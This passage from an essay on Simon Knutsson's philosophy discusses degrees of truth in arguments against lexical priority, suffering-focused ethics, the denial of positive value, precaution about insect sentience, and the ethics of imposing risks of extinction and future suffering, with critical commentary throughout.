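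Transitivity is harder to carry over. If it is true to degree x that a is at least as bad as b, and to degree y that b is at least as bad as c, how true must it be that a is at least as bad as c? Knutsson takes ten answers from the literature on preferences that come in degrees. He sets two aside, one because it can produce degrees above 1. Three others are stronger than min-transitivity and also make the argument valid. The table gives the remaining five and his results for the claim that it is completely true that the first bad has priority over the last.

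| Form of transitivity | Least degree to which a is at least as bad as c | Sequence argument |
|---|---|---|
| Min-transitivity | The lower of x and y | Valid |
| Product transitivity | x multiplied by y | Valid |
| Sensitive transitivity | Above 0, if x and y are both above 0 | Valid with finitely many truth values, invalid with infinitely many |
| Weak min-transitivity | The lower of x and y, but only if each comparison is at least as true as its reverse | Invalid with four or more truth values, undecided with three |
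| Δ-transitivity | x + y − 1 | Invalid with three or more truth values |

An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. A chain of 100 links runs from a vast amount of mild discomfort to some amount of torture. Each link is the claim that an amount of one bad is at least as bad as some amount of the next, slightly more severe bad, and each claim is true to degree 0.99. The conclusion is that the discomfort is at least as bad as the torture.

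Under min-transitivity, the conclusion is at least as true as the least true link in the chain, so it is true to at least 0.99. Under product transitivity, the guaranteed degree of truth is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. Under Δ-transitivity, each link lowers the guaranteed degree by 0.01, so it falls to 0 after 100 links. It can then be completely true that the torture is worse, even though every link is almost completely true.

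The example compares only particular amounts, while Knutsson's theorems concern lexical priority, which covers every amount of the milder bad. But it illustrates why a defender of lexical priority can accept the weaker forms of transitivity without accepting a sharp break between neighbours in the sequence.

### Priority that is only partly true

A defender could also claim that it is true only to a high degree, say 0.95, that torture has priority over mild headaches. This does not help under min-transitivity, because some item in the sequence must still have priority over the next to a degree of at least 0.95. Under product transitivity, the degree can be below 0.95 for every pair of neighbours.

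The improvement may be small in a short sequence. In Knutsson's simplest model, with three bads and a priority of 0.99 between the first and the last, product transitivity requires a priority of at least 0.9 at each of the two steps. He suggests that longer sequences might avoid this problem. The arithmetic gives this some support, since with 100 equal steps the same rule would require only about 0.05 at each. He leaves open how low the priorities can be in a long sequence where the comparisons also respond sensibly to changes in amount.

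He constructs one such model for three bads, using Δ-transitivity. Under his formula, one unit of the worst bad is worse than any number of units of the mildest to degree 0.55, and nine units are worse to degree 0.67. As the number of units of the worst bad grows, the degree approaches 0.7, the degree to which the worst bad has priority over the mildest. The worst bad has priority over the middle one, and the middle one over the mildest, only to degree 0.5.

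Knutsson also gives a reason to doubt the stronger forms of transitivity. Suppose that, for two very different bads, it is true to degree 0.25 that 100 units of the first are at least as bad as 100 units of the second, and true to degree 0.25 that 100 units of the second are at least as bad as 101 units of the first. Min-transitivity then implies that it is true to at least degree 0.25 that 100 units of the first bad are at least as bad as 101 units of the same bad, when the degree should plainly be 0. A critic can avoid this by applying transitivity only to comparisons between different kinds of bads. Knutsson thinks product transitivity with this restriction is the most promising basis for a sequence argument, though he credits Vinding with the objection that the restriction may be ad hoc.

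Knutsson concludes that there seem to be few ways to make a convincing sequence argument in this framework. This result is conditional, because he mostly sets aside whether the premises are plausible and whether priority between neighbours is a problem. Someone who accepts min-transitivity, perhaps the most widely used form, still has a valid argument against lexical priority. Knutsson also doesn't settle what a degree of truth is, which makes it hard to judge which form of transitivity is right. Two years later he wrote that he would interpret degrees of truth as degrees of agreement. This makes Δ-transitivity easier to accept, since a person might agree almost fully with each of 100 steps and not at all with the conclusion.

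### A moral view without a grand theory

The *Synthese* article tests an objection to lexical priority, but Knutsson says only on his website that he finds the idea plausible. Much of his work is divided in the same way. He uses the website for essays, drafts on which he invites comments, and material he left out of journal articles, such as the appendix on moral intuitions that he cut from the world destruction article. He also posted the final manuscript of the logic article there, peer-reviewed but not yet copy-edited.

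Knutsson (2023) gives the fullest statement of his own ethics in *My moral view*, on the website of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS). He starts from the ideas that people should focus on reducing severe suffering and that they should behave well. For the first idea, he cites the philosopher Clark Wolf's principle that the way to address misery is to help those who are miserable, not to counterbalance it by creating more happy people. Knutsson thinks extreme suffering matters most, but he also wants to reduce humiliation, ruined lives and acts such as ignoring harm, all for their own sake.

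Behaving well includes being considerate and honest, and not being manipulative. Many consequentialists would recommend these traits because they usually lead to good results, but Knutsson considers them as fundamental to morality as anything else. He asks the reader to imagine people who always act perfectly but have sadistic desires and would severely harm others if they had the chance. He thinks they would be morally better without those desires, even though their actions would be the same.

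Knutsson doubts that ethics needs an overarching theory such as utilitarianism. In his experience, people excuse the monstrous implications of their favourite theory by saying that every theory has some, when they could decline to choose a theory. Others hesitate over plainly immoral behaviour because they cannot calculate its overall consequences. He prefers to weigh the considerations in each case. He does not give moral principles lexical priority over one another, so an act that reduces the most suffering may be wrong if it is manipulative, and breaking a promise may be right if it reduces enough suffering.

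Knutsson considers it an advantage that his view has no implausible implications, though he denies that he adopted it to escape objections such as world destruction. It has this advantage partly because it has few definite implications. Two people who accept the view could disagree about how much suffering would justify a lie, and the view would not settle their disagreement, which Knutsson leaves to moral judgement. This lack of precision makes comparison with utilitarianism uneven, because critics can test a precise theory against invented cases much more easily than they can test a list of considerations.

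### The denial of positive value

Knutsson also holds that nothing has positive final value, meaning that nothing is good for its own sake, apart from preventing or relieving something bad. On this view, an empty world is the best possible, so adding happy beings would not improve it. He avoids calling the empty world good because he thinks "better" and "worse" are clearer than "good" and "bad". He describes these claims as less essential parts of his view, and his practical advice does not depend on them.

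In *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, Knutsson and Vinding (2024) explain the idea by contrasting flawless and flawed lives. They picture only a ceiling, at which a life has no flaws of any kind, and real lives at various distances below it. Most people instead picture a neutral level with good lives above it and bad lives below. Knutsson and Vinding accept that people feel excitement and gladness, but deny that such feelings are a positive counterpart to suffering.

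In a draft on his website, *Undisturbedness as the hedonic ceiling*, Knutsson (2022) defends the related claim that no experience feels better than one completely free of disturbance. He lists more than a hundred disturbances, from agony and grief to boredom, effort and the feeling that something ought to be better. Epicurus and Schopenhauer held similar views.

Knutsson's evidence is partly introspective. Whenever he pays attention to his experience, he finds some disturbance, such as slight discomfort where the floor presses against the soles of his feet. He finds nothing in the experiences people call pleasant that would put them above neutral. They seem to him merely less troubled than usual, as when a fascinating activity relieves boredom or a spa visit relieves tension. He also cites Roger Thisdell, a meditation teacher, who reports that a drug known for producing intense bliss felt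 no better than the least disturbed he had ever felt.

Many people find it implausible to deny that some experiences are good. The philosopher Tim O'Keefe imagines someone who is hydrated, full and warm, and then greatly enjoys a piece of chocolate. Knutsson answers that such a person could still have all sorts of disturbances. One of his correspondents proposed imagining an experience with no disturbances and then adding the taste of a dessert. Knutsson replies that the taste would not make the experience better, and that people expect it to because desserts normally relieve boredom, hunger or want.

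He adds that two people might have the same sensation but classify it differently, with one calling it unpleasant and the other not. Knutsson thinks this is a likely reason some people report no disturbance, but he concedes that he cannot show in the draft that his own classification is correct.

This answer weakens his evidence as much as his critics'. If people can mistake mild discomfort for a neutral state, Knutsson can mistake pleasure for mere relief. Two other correspondents pointed out that disturbances too faint to notice should not make an experience much worse, yet some experiences seem far better than those in which people notice no disturbance. Relief does not easily explain so large a difference. The draft aims only to show that the idea is not easily refuted, and it does make the usual counterexamples less decisive. It gives much less support to the unqualified claim in *My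 moral view* that there are no positive experiences.

### Population ethics

The denial of positive value has large consequences for population ethics. In *Answers in population ethics were published long ago*, a draft he posted on his website in April 2024, Knutsson (2024) disputes the common view that the field is exceptionally difficult and that all its theories have counterintuitive implications. He thinks that Hermann Vetter, Clark Wolf, David Benatar and Christoph Fehige had given much of the answer by 1998. Wolf, for instance, ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain, and uses other principles only to break ties. Fehige compares a person whose preferences are all satisfied to a full barrel, which loses a glass of water when a preference is frustrated but can never be more than full.

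The opposing case rests partly on six theorems by Arrhenius, each proving that no theory can satisfy a certain set of conditions. According to Knutsson, four of them assume that higher positive welfare for some people can counterbalance negative welfare for someone else. The other two concern populations in which everyone has positive welfare, and assume that a small population with high welfare is at least as good as a larger one with low welfare. Knutsson rejects the first assumption as immoral, and the second does not trouble him because he thinks there is no positive welfare to compare.

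Knutsson is entitled to reject counterbalancing, since the theorems prove only that the conditions cannot all be true. But rejecting it implies that no amount of happiness for others could make up for adding a single life that was even slightly bad. He accepts this, and also accepts that having children is generally wrong. He acknowledges that the disagreement comes down mainly to differing judgements, so when he calls these works "answers" he is reporting which judgements he shares.

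He also offers a social explanation for why others see the field differently. People who think population ethics is unsolved are more likely to make a career of it, and in his experience authors get approval more easily from reviewers and editors who share their intuitions. He repeats his 2019 complaint about coordinated guidelines and accuses some writers associated with effective altruism of leaving out pessimistic work to recruit newcomers. These pressures may well exist, but they do not show which judgements are mistaken. Selection also affects suffering-focused writing, much of which appears on the websites of people and organisations already committed to suffering-focused views.

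### The introduction with Vinding

Knutsson and Vinding published their introduction on CRS's website in August 2024 and also posted it on the EA Forum. It covers a wider range of views than Knutsson's own, including some that give weight to happiness and others that include rights or strict prohibitions. Ragnar Ohlsson, for example, held that benefits to people whose lives are already acceptable can never outweigh the wrong of causing someone unbearable suffering.

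The two authors argue that preventing severe suffering is always more important than creating positive final value, even if such value exists. Their case therefore does not depend on denying that it exists, a position they call controversial. Failing to create a happy being leaves no victim, whereas severe suffering has a victim who may find it unbearable and deny that anything could make up for it. The authors think others should respect that judgement.

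Knutsson and Vinding then consider an objection from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Negative utilitarianism implies that it would be better to create nothing than to create a world with billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache, and Hurka calls this absurd. Knutsson and Vinding reply that rival theories may have worse implications, and that such imaginary choices may reveal little about what to do when nobody can create populations at will.

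Knutsson and Vinding's argument about victims does not apply to this case, because a brief toothache is not severe suffering and the person with it might gladly accept it for an ecstatic life. Someone who believes in positive final value can therefore agree with Hurka about the toothache and with Knutsson and Vinding about torture. Preferring the empty world in Hurka's case requires a stronger premise, such as Knutsson's view that the happiness of those billions has no positive value.

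## Risk: precaution about animals and the ethics of preventing extinction

In his writings on risk, Knutsson relies less on his denial of positive value and more on widely shared ideas about when it is acceptable to endanger others. Some of these ideas come from Christian Munthe, a professor of practical philosophy at the University of Gothenburg. Munthe co-supervised Knutsson's master's thesis there in 2015 and published an article with him in 2017.

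### Munthe and the price of precaution

Munthe holds that there is always a moral reason against creating a risk, so people should avoid doing so unless they have good enough reasons for it. Someone who stores explosives unsafely in an apartment building acts irresponsibly even if the explosives never go off.

Precaution also has drawbacks. In *Precaution and Ethics*, a book for EKAH, the Swiss ethics committee on biotechnology, Munthe lists the time and money it takes, any new risks it creates, and the benefits people miss while they wait. He imagines a genetically modified crop that needs none of the toxins and artificial fertilisers of modern farming, but might one day alter the ecosystem and seriously harm people and animals. Researchers could always gather more evidence about the crop, but the damage from current farming would continue in the meantime. Waiting indefinitely would be unreasonable,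 and so would planting the crop on a large scale without any precautions. An ethics of risk therefore has to explain how large a burden is acceptable for the sake of precaution.

In *The Price of Precaution*, Munthe argues that a harm is always at least as important as a benefit of the same size, so imposing a risk of harm is at least as irresponsible as preventing an equal chance of benefit. He also suggests that once some option offers an acceptable mix of risks and chances, riskier options become harder to justify.

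### A virtue instead of a rule

In *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals* (2017), Knutsson and Munthe apply this thinking to fish, crustaceans, snails, insects and other animals that may or may not be sentient (able to feel pain or suffer). Other writers had already used this uncertainty to recommend particular acts, such as anaesthetising insects before experiments and replacing lawns with gravel.

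Some of these recommendations rely on calculations, such as one by the philosopher Oscar Horta that Knutsson quotes in his master's thesis, *The Moral Importance of Invertebrates Such as Insects* (2015). There are at least 10¹⁸ insects. If the probability that they are sentient is only 0.01, they deserve as much concern as 10¹⁶ animals that certainly can suffer. If a mammal's well-being also counts 10,000 times as much as an insect's, the insects still matter as much as 10¹² mammals.

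Knutsson and Munthe doubt that such reasoning can settle what to do in most cases. They describe six difficulties:

- Researchers disagree about which mental properties sentience requires, as well as about which animals have them.
- Little is known about how severely these animals can suffer, if they suffer at all.
- Some moral theories give no weight to numbers. Even if numbers count, an elephant's brain might contain structures resembling many ant brains, so it is unclear whether one ant should count as much as one elephant.
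- Sparing the insects on a crop changes the size and make-up of insect populations, which could increase suffering overall.
- Staying at home to avoid killing insects on the road can damage a relationship with a relative, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other.
- Time and money spent on insects could have helped other animals, and if insects are not sentient, the effort achieves nothing for them.

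The two authors still accept definite advice where caution requires little sacrifice. Someone choosing between a silk tie and a synthetic one should arguably buy the synthetic one, and a teacher can anaesthetise insects with a few minutes of cold or carbon dioxide. For harder cases, they focus on character rather than acts. They argue that if there are sound scientific reasons to think some beings may suffer, a decent person would be disposed to notice those beings and consider their possible interests. There are such reasons for certain fish and invertebrates, which people sometimes encounter or affect, so a decent character includes this disposition.

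One of Knutsson and Munthe's examples is a walk in the forest, where the walker may step on small animals. They leave open whether a virtuous person would stay at home, and claim only that such a person would be aware of the possible harm and let it affect the decision. For most people this would be a considerable change in how they see a situation, even before they start to reason about it. Knutsson and Munthe think several ethical traditions, including Aristotle's and Hume's, can support the virtue, and they present it as a complement to rules about acts.

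Treating precaution as a virtue of character makes it less demanding, but it still takes attention, which is limited, and Knutsson and Munthe themselves count wasted attention as a drawback. A bigger weakness is that two people could both have the virtue and behave quite differently. Knutsson and Munthe expect the virtue to change behaviour over time, but they offer no evidence of how much.

This matters most for legislation. *Animal sentience*, a 2022 review that cites their article, finds precautionary reasoning particularly compelling when deciding which animals the law should protect. Farmers raise at least 250 billion decapod crustaceans a year, and practices such as live boiling are likely to cause great suffering if the animals are sentient. Being attentive to crustaceans does not settle whether a legislator should include them.

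The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood, whom Knutsson and Munthe quote on teaching students compassion, later argued for virtue ethics over a precautionary principle for animal sentience. He reasoned that if the evidence of suffering turned out to be wrong, restrictions on research would be unjustified for utilitarians and defenders of rights, but cultivating a virtue would still make sense. His point is reasonable for a teacher or researcher deciding how to treat insects, but a legislature would still have to make a decision about crustaceans.

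### The ethics of imposing risk

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, published in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* in March, turns to much larger risks. He again avoids relying on a general theory such as utilitarianism. He considers four things that people might call risks or disasters:

- personal disasters, such as a serious illness or bereavement;
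- the possibility that positive value, such as new happy lives, will not come into existence;
- extinction;
- s-risks.

He discusses them together because reducing one can increase another, and because resources spent on one can't be spent on the others. The word "purported" in the title signals his doubt that missing happiness is a risk or disaster at all.

Drawing on the literature on the ethics of risk, Knutsson holds that imposing a risk is worse when the possible harm is great, when the person exposed has not consented, or when someone else stands to benefit, especially if that person also makes the decision. An old hermit who swims alone despite the danger of drowning risks great harm but has chosen to do so, and nobody else stands to benefit, as long as nobody else is affected.

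Of the features he adds, he most emphasizes that the benefit is pure, meaning that it does not reduce anything bad. Pure benefits are rarer than they seem, since entertainment often relieves boredom and convenience relieves frustration. A possible example is making a meal more pleasurable with no other effect. Another is coming into existence with a happy life, if that is a benefit.

Knutsson illustrates the difference with a car journey. Someone drives a badly injured person to the hospital less cautiously than usual, because without urgent treatment the person will develop a chronically painful condition. This seems right, even though it slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. Driving the same way only to intensify another person's pleasure seems unjustifiable, or at least much worse.

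Most readers will probably agree about both journeys, but the two benefits differ in size as well as in kind, since chronic pain is a serious harm and a little extra pleasure is a minor gain. Speeding to relieve someone's mild itch would also seem wrong, even though relieving an itch is not a pure benefit. The case would test the idea better if the pleasure mattered as much to the person as avoiding chronic pain.

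### Different people in different futures

Knutsson's main argument concerns attempts to fill the future with value, for example by settling space and creating vast numbers of new beings. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Such attempts create a risk of extreme suffering on an enormous scale. Future beings might be able to suffer more intensely than anyone can now, and there could be far more of them.
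2. A very good future and a very bad one would differ so much that different individuals would plausibly live in them.
3. The victims in the bad future would therefore never have had a chance of the happy lives in the good one.
4. The victims cannot consent, because they do not exist when others take the risk.
5. The happy lives in the good future would be a pure benefit, if they are a benefit at all.
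6. It is especially problematic to expose some individuals to extreme harm, without their consent, for the pure benefit of others.
7. People who want to create future value should therefore choose measures that keep the risk of severe suffering low.

A risky operation is different, because the patient who risks complications is also the one who may recover. Knutsson makes a similar argument about people who value the future for the sake of science or civilisation itself. He compares their view with accepting the misery and death of innocent people for national glory, and thinks it would be hard to explain why the glory of a whole civilisation is a better excuse.

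The argument depends more on the first step than on the point about identity. Almost any major policy affects which people will be born centuries later, and some of them might have terrible lives. Settling space could be worse than most policies if it increases the probability or scale of severe suffering. Knutsson gives reasons to expect this but doesn't estimate how large the increase would be. The fifth step also needs a qualification, because people in a good future might relieve suffering that would have occurred without them, such as that of wild animals. In that case their existence would not be a pure benefit.

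### What this means for extinction

Knutsson does not regard extinction as a separate moral concern. If it happens through mass death, the deaths and suffering are personal disasters, and ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because there are more of them. If the concern is that happy people will never exist, his argument about future value applies. Some people value a species, a culture or human knowledge for its own sake. Knutsson doubts that these have such value, and thinks that even if they do, people would have to weigh it against extreme suffering.

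He adds that there can be something selfish about preventing extinction, because people may do it partly for their own benefit while exposing later generations to the risk of terrible harm.

He concludes that measures to prevent extinction or to create positive value should also reduce, or at least not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. In the article's abstract, he writes that such measures should "generally" do so, but he omits "generally" at the end of the article.

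Without that qualification, the conclusion is stricter than his argument supports. Preventing extinction can save billions of living people from death, which is not a pure benefit. Knutsson lets the driver slightly increase the danger to pedestrians to spare one person chronic pain, so saving billions of lives might justify a slight increase in some other risk. He could answer that s-risks are so much worse than a car accident that even a slight increase is too much, but he would need to compare the probabilities and stakes, which he does not do. The conclusion is much easier to defend as a general presumption.

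### The measures he favours

Knutsson looks for measures that would be useful whatever someone's priorities are. Improving political institutions and preventing wars between great powers could reduce s-risks, prevent extinction and make a good future more likely. He focuses most on moral improvement and preventing the most dangerous conflicts.

Moral improvement could come through learning, social change or biological enhancement. Knutsson wants less sadism, psychopathy and vengefulness, and more compassion, fairness and caution. He also proposes helping the victims of wars of aggression or revenge in ways that strengthen their defences. This would relieve suffering now and, he suggests, might discourage later aggressors, though he doesn't offer evidence for that deterrent effect.

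Some of the traits he recommends are less neutral than compassion. He favours contentment, including the attitude that there are enough people already and that a planet without sentient beings is fine as it is. People with this attitude might feel less need to create new beings, which could reduce s-risks. But someone who values future happiness would see the attitude as giving up something important, not as moral improvement.

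He also suggests that philosophical ideas can increase s-risks, such as the idea that adding happy lives is important even if it means more extreme suffering. He says this is no reason to silence an idea, which is consistent with his objection to the 2019 guidelines.

Knutsson discusses artificial intelligence only briefly in the article. He takes two measures from earlier work on s-risks: avoiding AI arms races and developing safety mechanisms to prevent s-risks. He thinks such mechanisms might also help prevent extinction and secure a good future. Someone who gives enough weight to those aims could still object that the resources would do more good elsewhere.

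### The working paper of 2022

In *Permissible moderate paths to human extinction*, a working paper on his website, Knutsson (2022) considers the narrower question of which actions affecting the likelihood of human extinction are permissible for someone who thinks extinction would be less bad than humanity's continued existence, or only that other things are more important than preventing it.

Knutsson is interested in ordinary activities such as writing, advising a government, and working in research and development, and he excludes killing, forced sterilisation, infiltration and sabotage. A person might argue for spending less on space colonisation and more on preventing violence. They might accept some risk of extinction from a biotechnology that could greatly reduce illness, or support firmer help for an invaded country because they worry less than others about escalation.

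He argues from equal treatment that because publishing and advising are generally acceptable, they are acceptable for this person too, unless there is a special reason against it. Likewise, if others may lobby or use other more dubious ways of gaining influence, so may this person. He rejects several possible special reasons, including that the views are dangerous or extremist, that acting on them is undemocratic, and that it conflicts with professional duties. He accepts that someone employed to monitor asteroids may have no right to let one hit the Earth, but sees nothing wrong with this person having the job.

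The argument is convincing for speech and open debate about budgets, but less so for decisions that themselves put people in danger. If officials approve a technology that might kill everyone, they expose billions of people to great harm without their consent, and many of those people may not benefit. Knutsson would emphasise these features three years later. The benefit need not be pure, since the purpose might be to reduce illness, but the officials would still need a strong justification, and equal treatment only means that they need the same justification as anyone else.

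### Readers who value future happiness

The 2025 argument does not depend on Knutsson's doubt that positive value exists. A reader who values future happiness can agree that it takes a strong reason to risk torture for some in order to create bliss for others, and can also support preventing a great war, which serves both aims.

They may disagree with Knutsson when the aims conflict. Some readers will think trillions of happy lives are a strong enough reason to accept a small risk. Knutsson says that greater benefits to others do not on their own justify imposing extreme suffering, but this is the point in dispute. Munthe's principle does not settle the dispute either, because even if a harm is at least as important as an equal benefit, a much larger benefit might still outweigh it.

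Munthe uses the ethics of risk to defend some effort to prevent extinction. His main concern in *The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe, 2019) is that the possible loss is so great that any amount of spending could look justified. He suggests stopping once precautions are good enough, or setting limits in advance. People should not give up on clean drinking water, for instance, to pay for a possible migration to other stars.

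Someone who gives s-risks overwhelming weight faces the same problem. Knutsson partly avoids it by using personal disasters as a reference point and by recommending that significant resources go to current suffering, though he does not say how much to allocate.

### Having children

The features Knutsson lists also seem to count against ordinary procreation. Parents expose a child to a risk of great harm without consent, and a happy existence is one of his candidates for a pure benefit. But the same child may suffer or flourish, so the point about different people in different futures does not apply. This makes having a child easier to justify than taking risks with the far future, although the parents still make the decision, perhaps partly for their own sake.

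Philosophers have debated this implication. *On Risk‑Based Arguments for Anti‑natalism* (Magnusson 2022), which Knutsson cites on pure benefits, examines several risk-based arguments for antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. According to the website antinatalism.info, the version Magnusson considers most robust starts from the principle that no one may impose a risk of catastrophic harm on others without consent unless their essential interests require it. The argument concludes that having children is wrong because it imposes such a risk on the child and the child's essential interests do not require it.

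Vance argues in *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism* that the risk of severe harm to a child is too high even if the child's life will be worth living overall. Narayanan (2026) defends the risk argument in a doctoral thesis against the replies that most children will probably have good lives, that it makes no sense to speak of consent before someone exists, and that biological parenthood is valuable enough to justify the risk. Pummer instead argues in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* that people can have a duty to bring about lives with less suffering rather than different lives with more. He presents this as a way to take future suffering seriously while avoiding implausible forms of antinatalism.

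Knutsson does not need to avoid the implication that his argument also counts against having children, because he includes both risk and lack of consent among the reasons against creating anyone. Readers who think it is usually fine to have children can still accept part of his argument about the far future, on the grounds that the possible suffering is much greater in scale and its victims would have had no chance of the benefit. But they cannot treat lack of consent and a pure benefit as decisive without also condemning most parents.

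### Acts and omissions

Knutsson suggests that some omissions may not count as imposing a risk, or may count for less. His example is an adult who decides not to have a child. The child might have reduced some risks to other people, but it seems a stretch to say that the adult imposed those risks. He says his analysis does not rely on this distinction, but he mentions it as a point in favour of preventing personal disasters by not creating new beings.

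The distinction could be unfair to people who try to prevent extinction if Knutsson applied it only to childlessness. Suppose an astronomer helps to deflect an asteroid, and centuries later a tyrant tortures people who would otherwise never have existed. The tyrant chose to harm them, so saying that the astronomer imposed the torture seems almost as much of a stretch as blaming the childless adult. Yet Knutsson describes efforts to preserve humanity as exposing future beings to risk.

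He could reply that the astronomer acts while the adult does not, and that people are responsible for dangers they can foresee. But in the 2022 paper, Knutsson wrote that once the other facts are known, deciding whether an omission caused extinction does little to establish what is permissible. By that standard, both the astronomer and the adult should consider all the consequences they expect from their choice, including the deaths the astronomer prevents.
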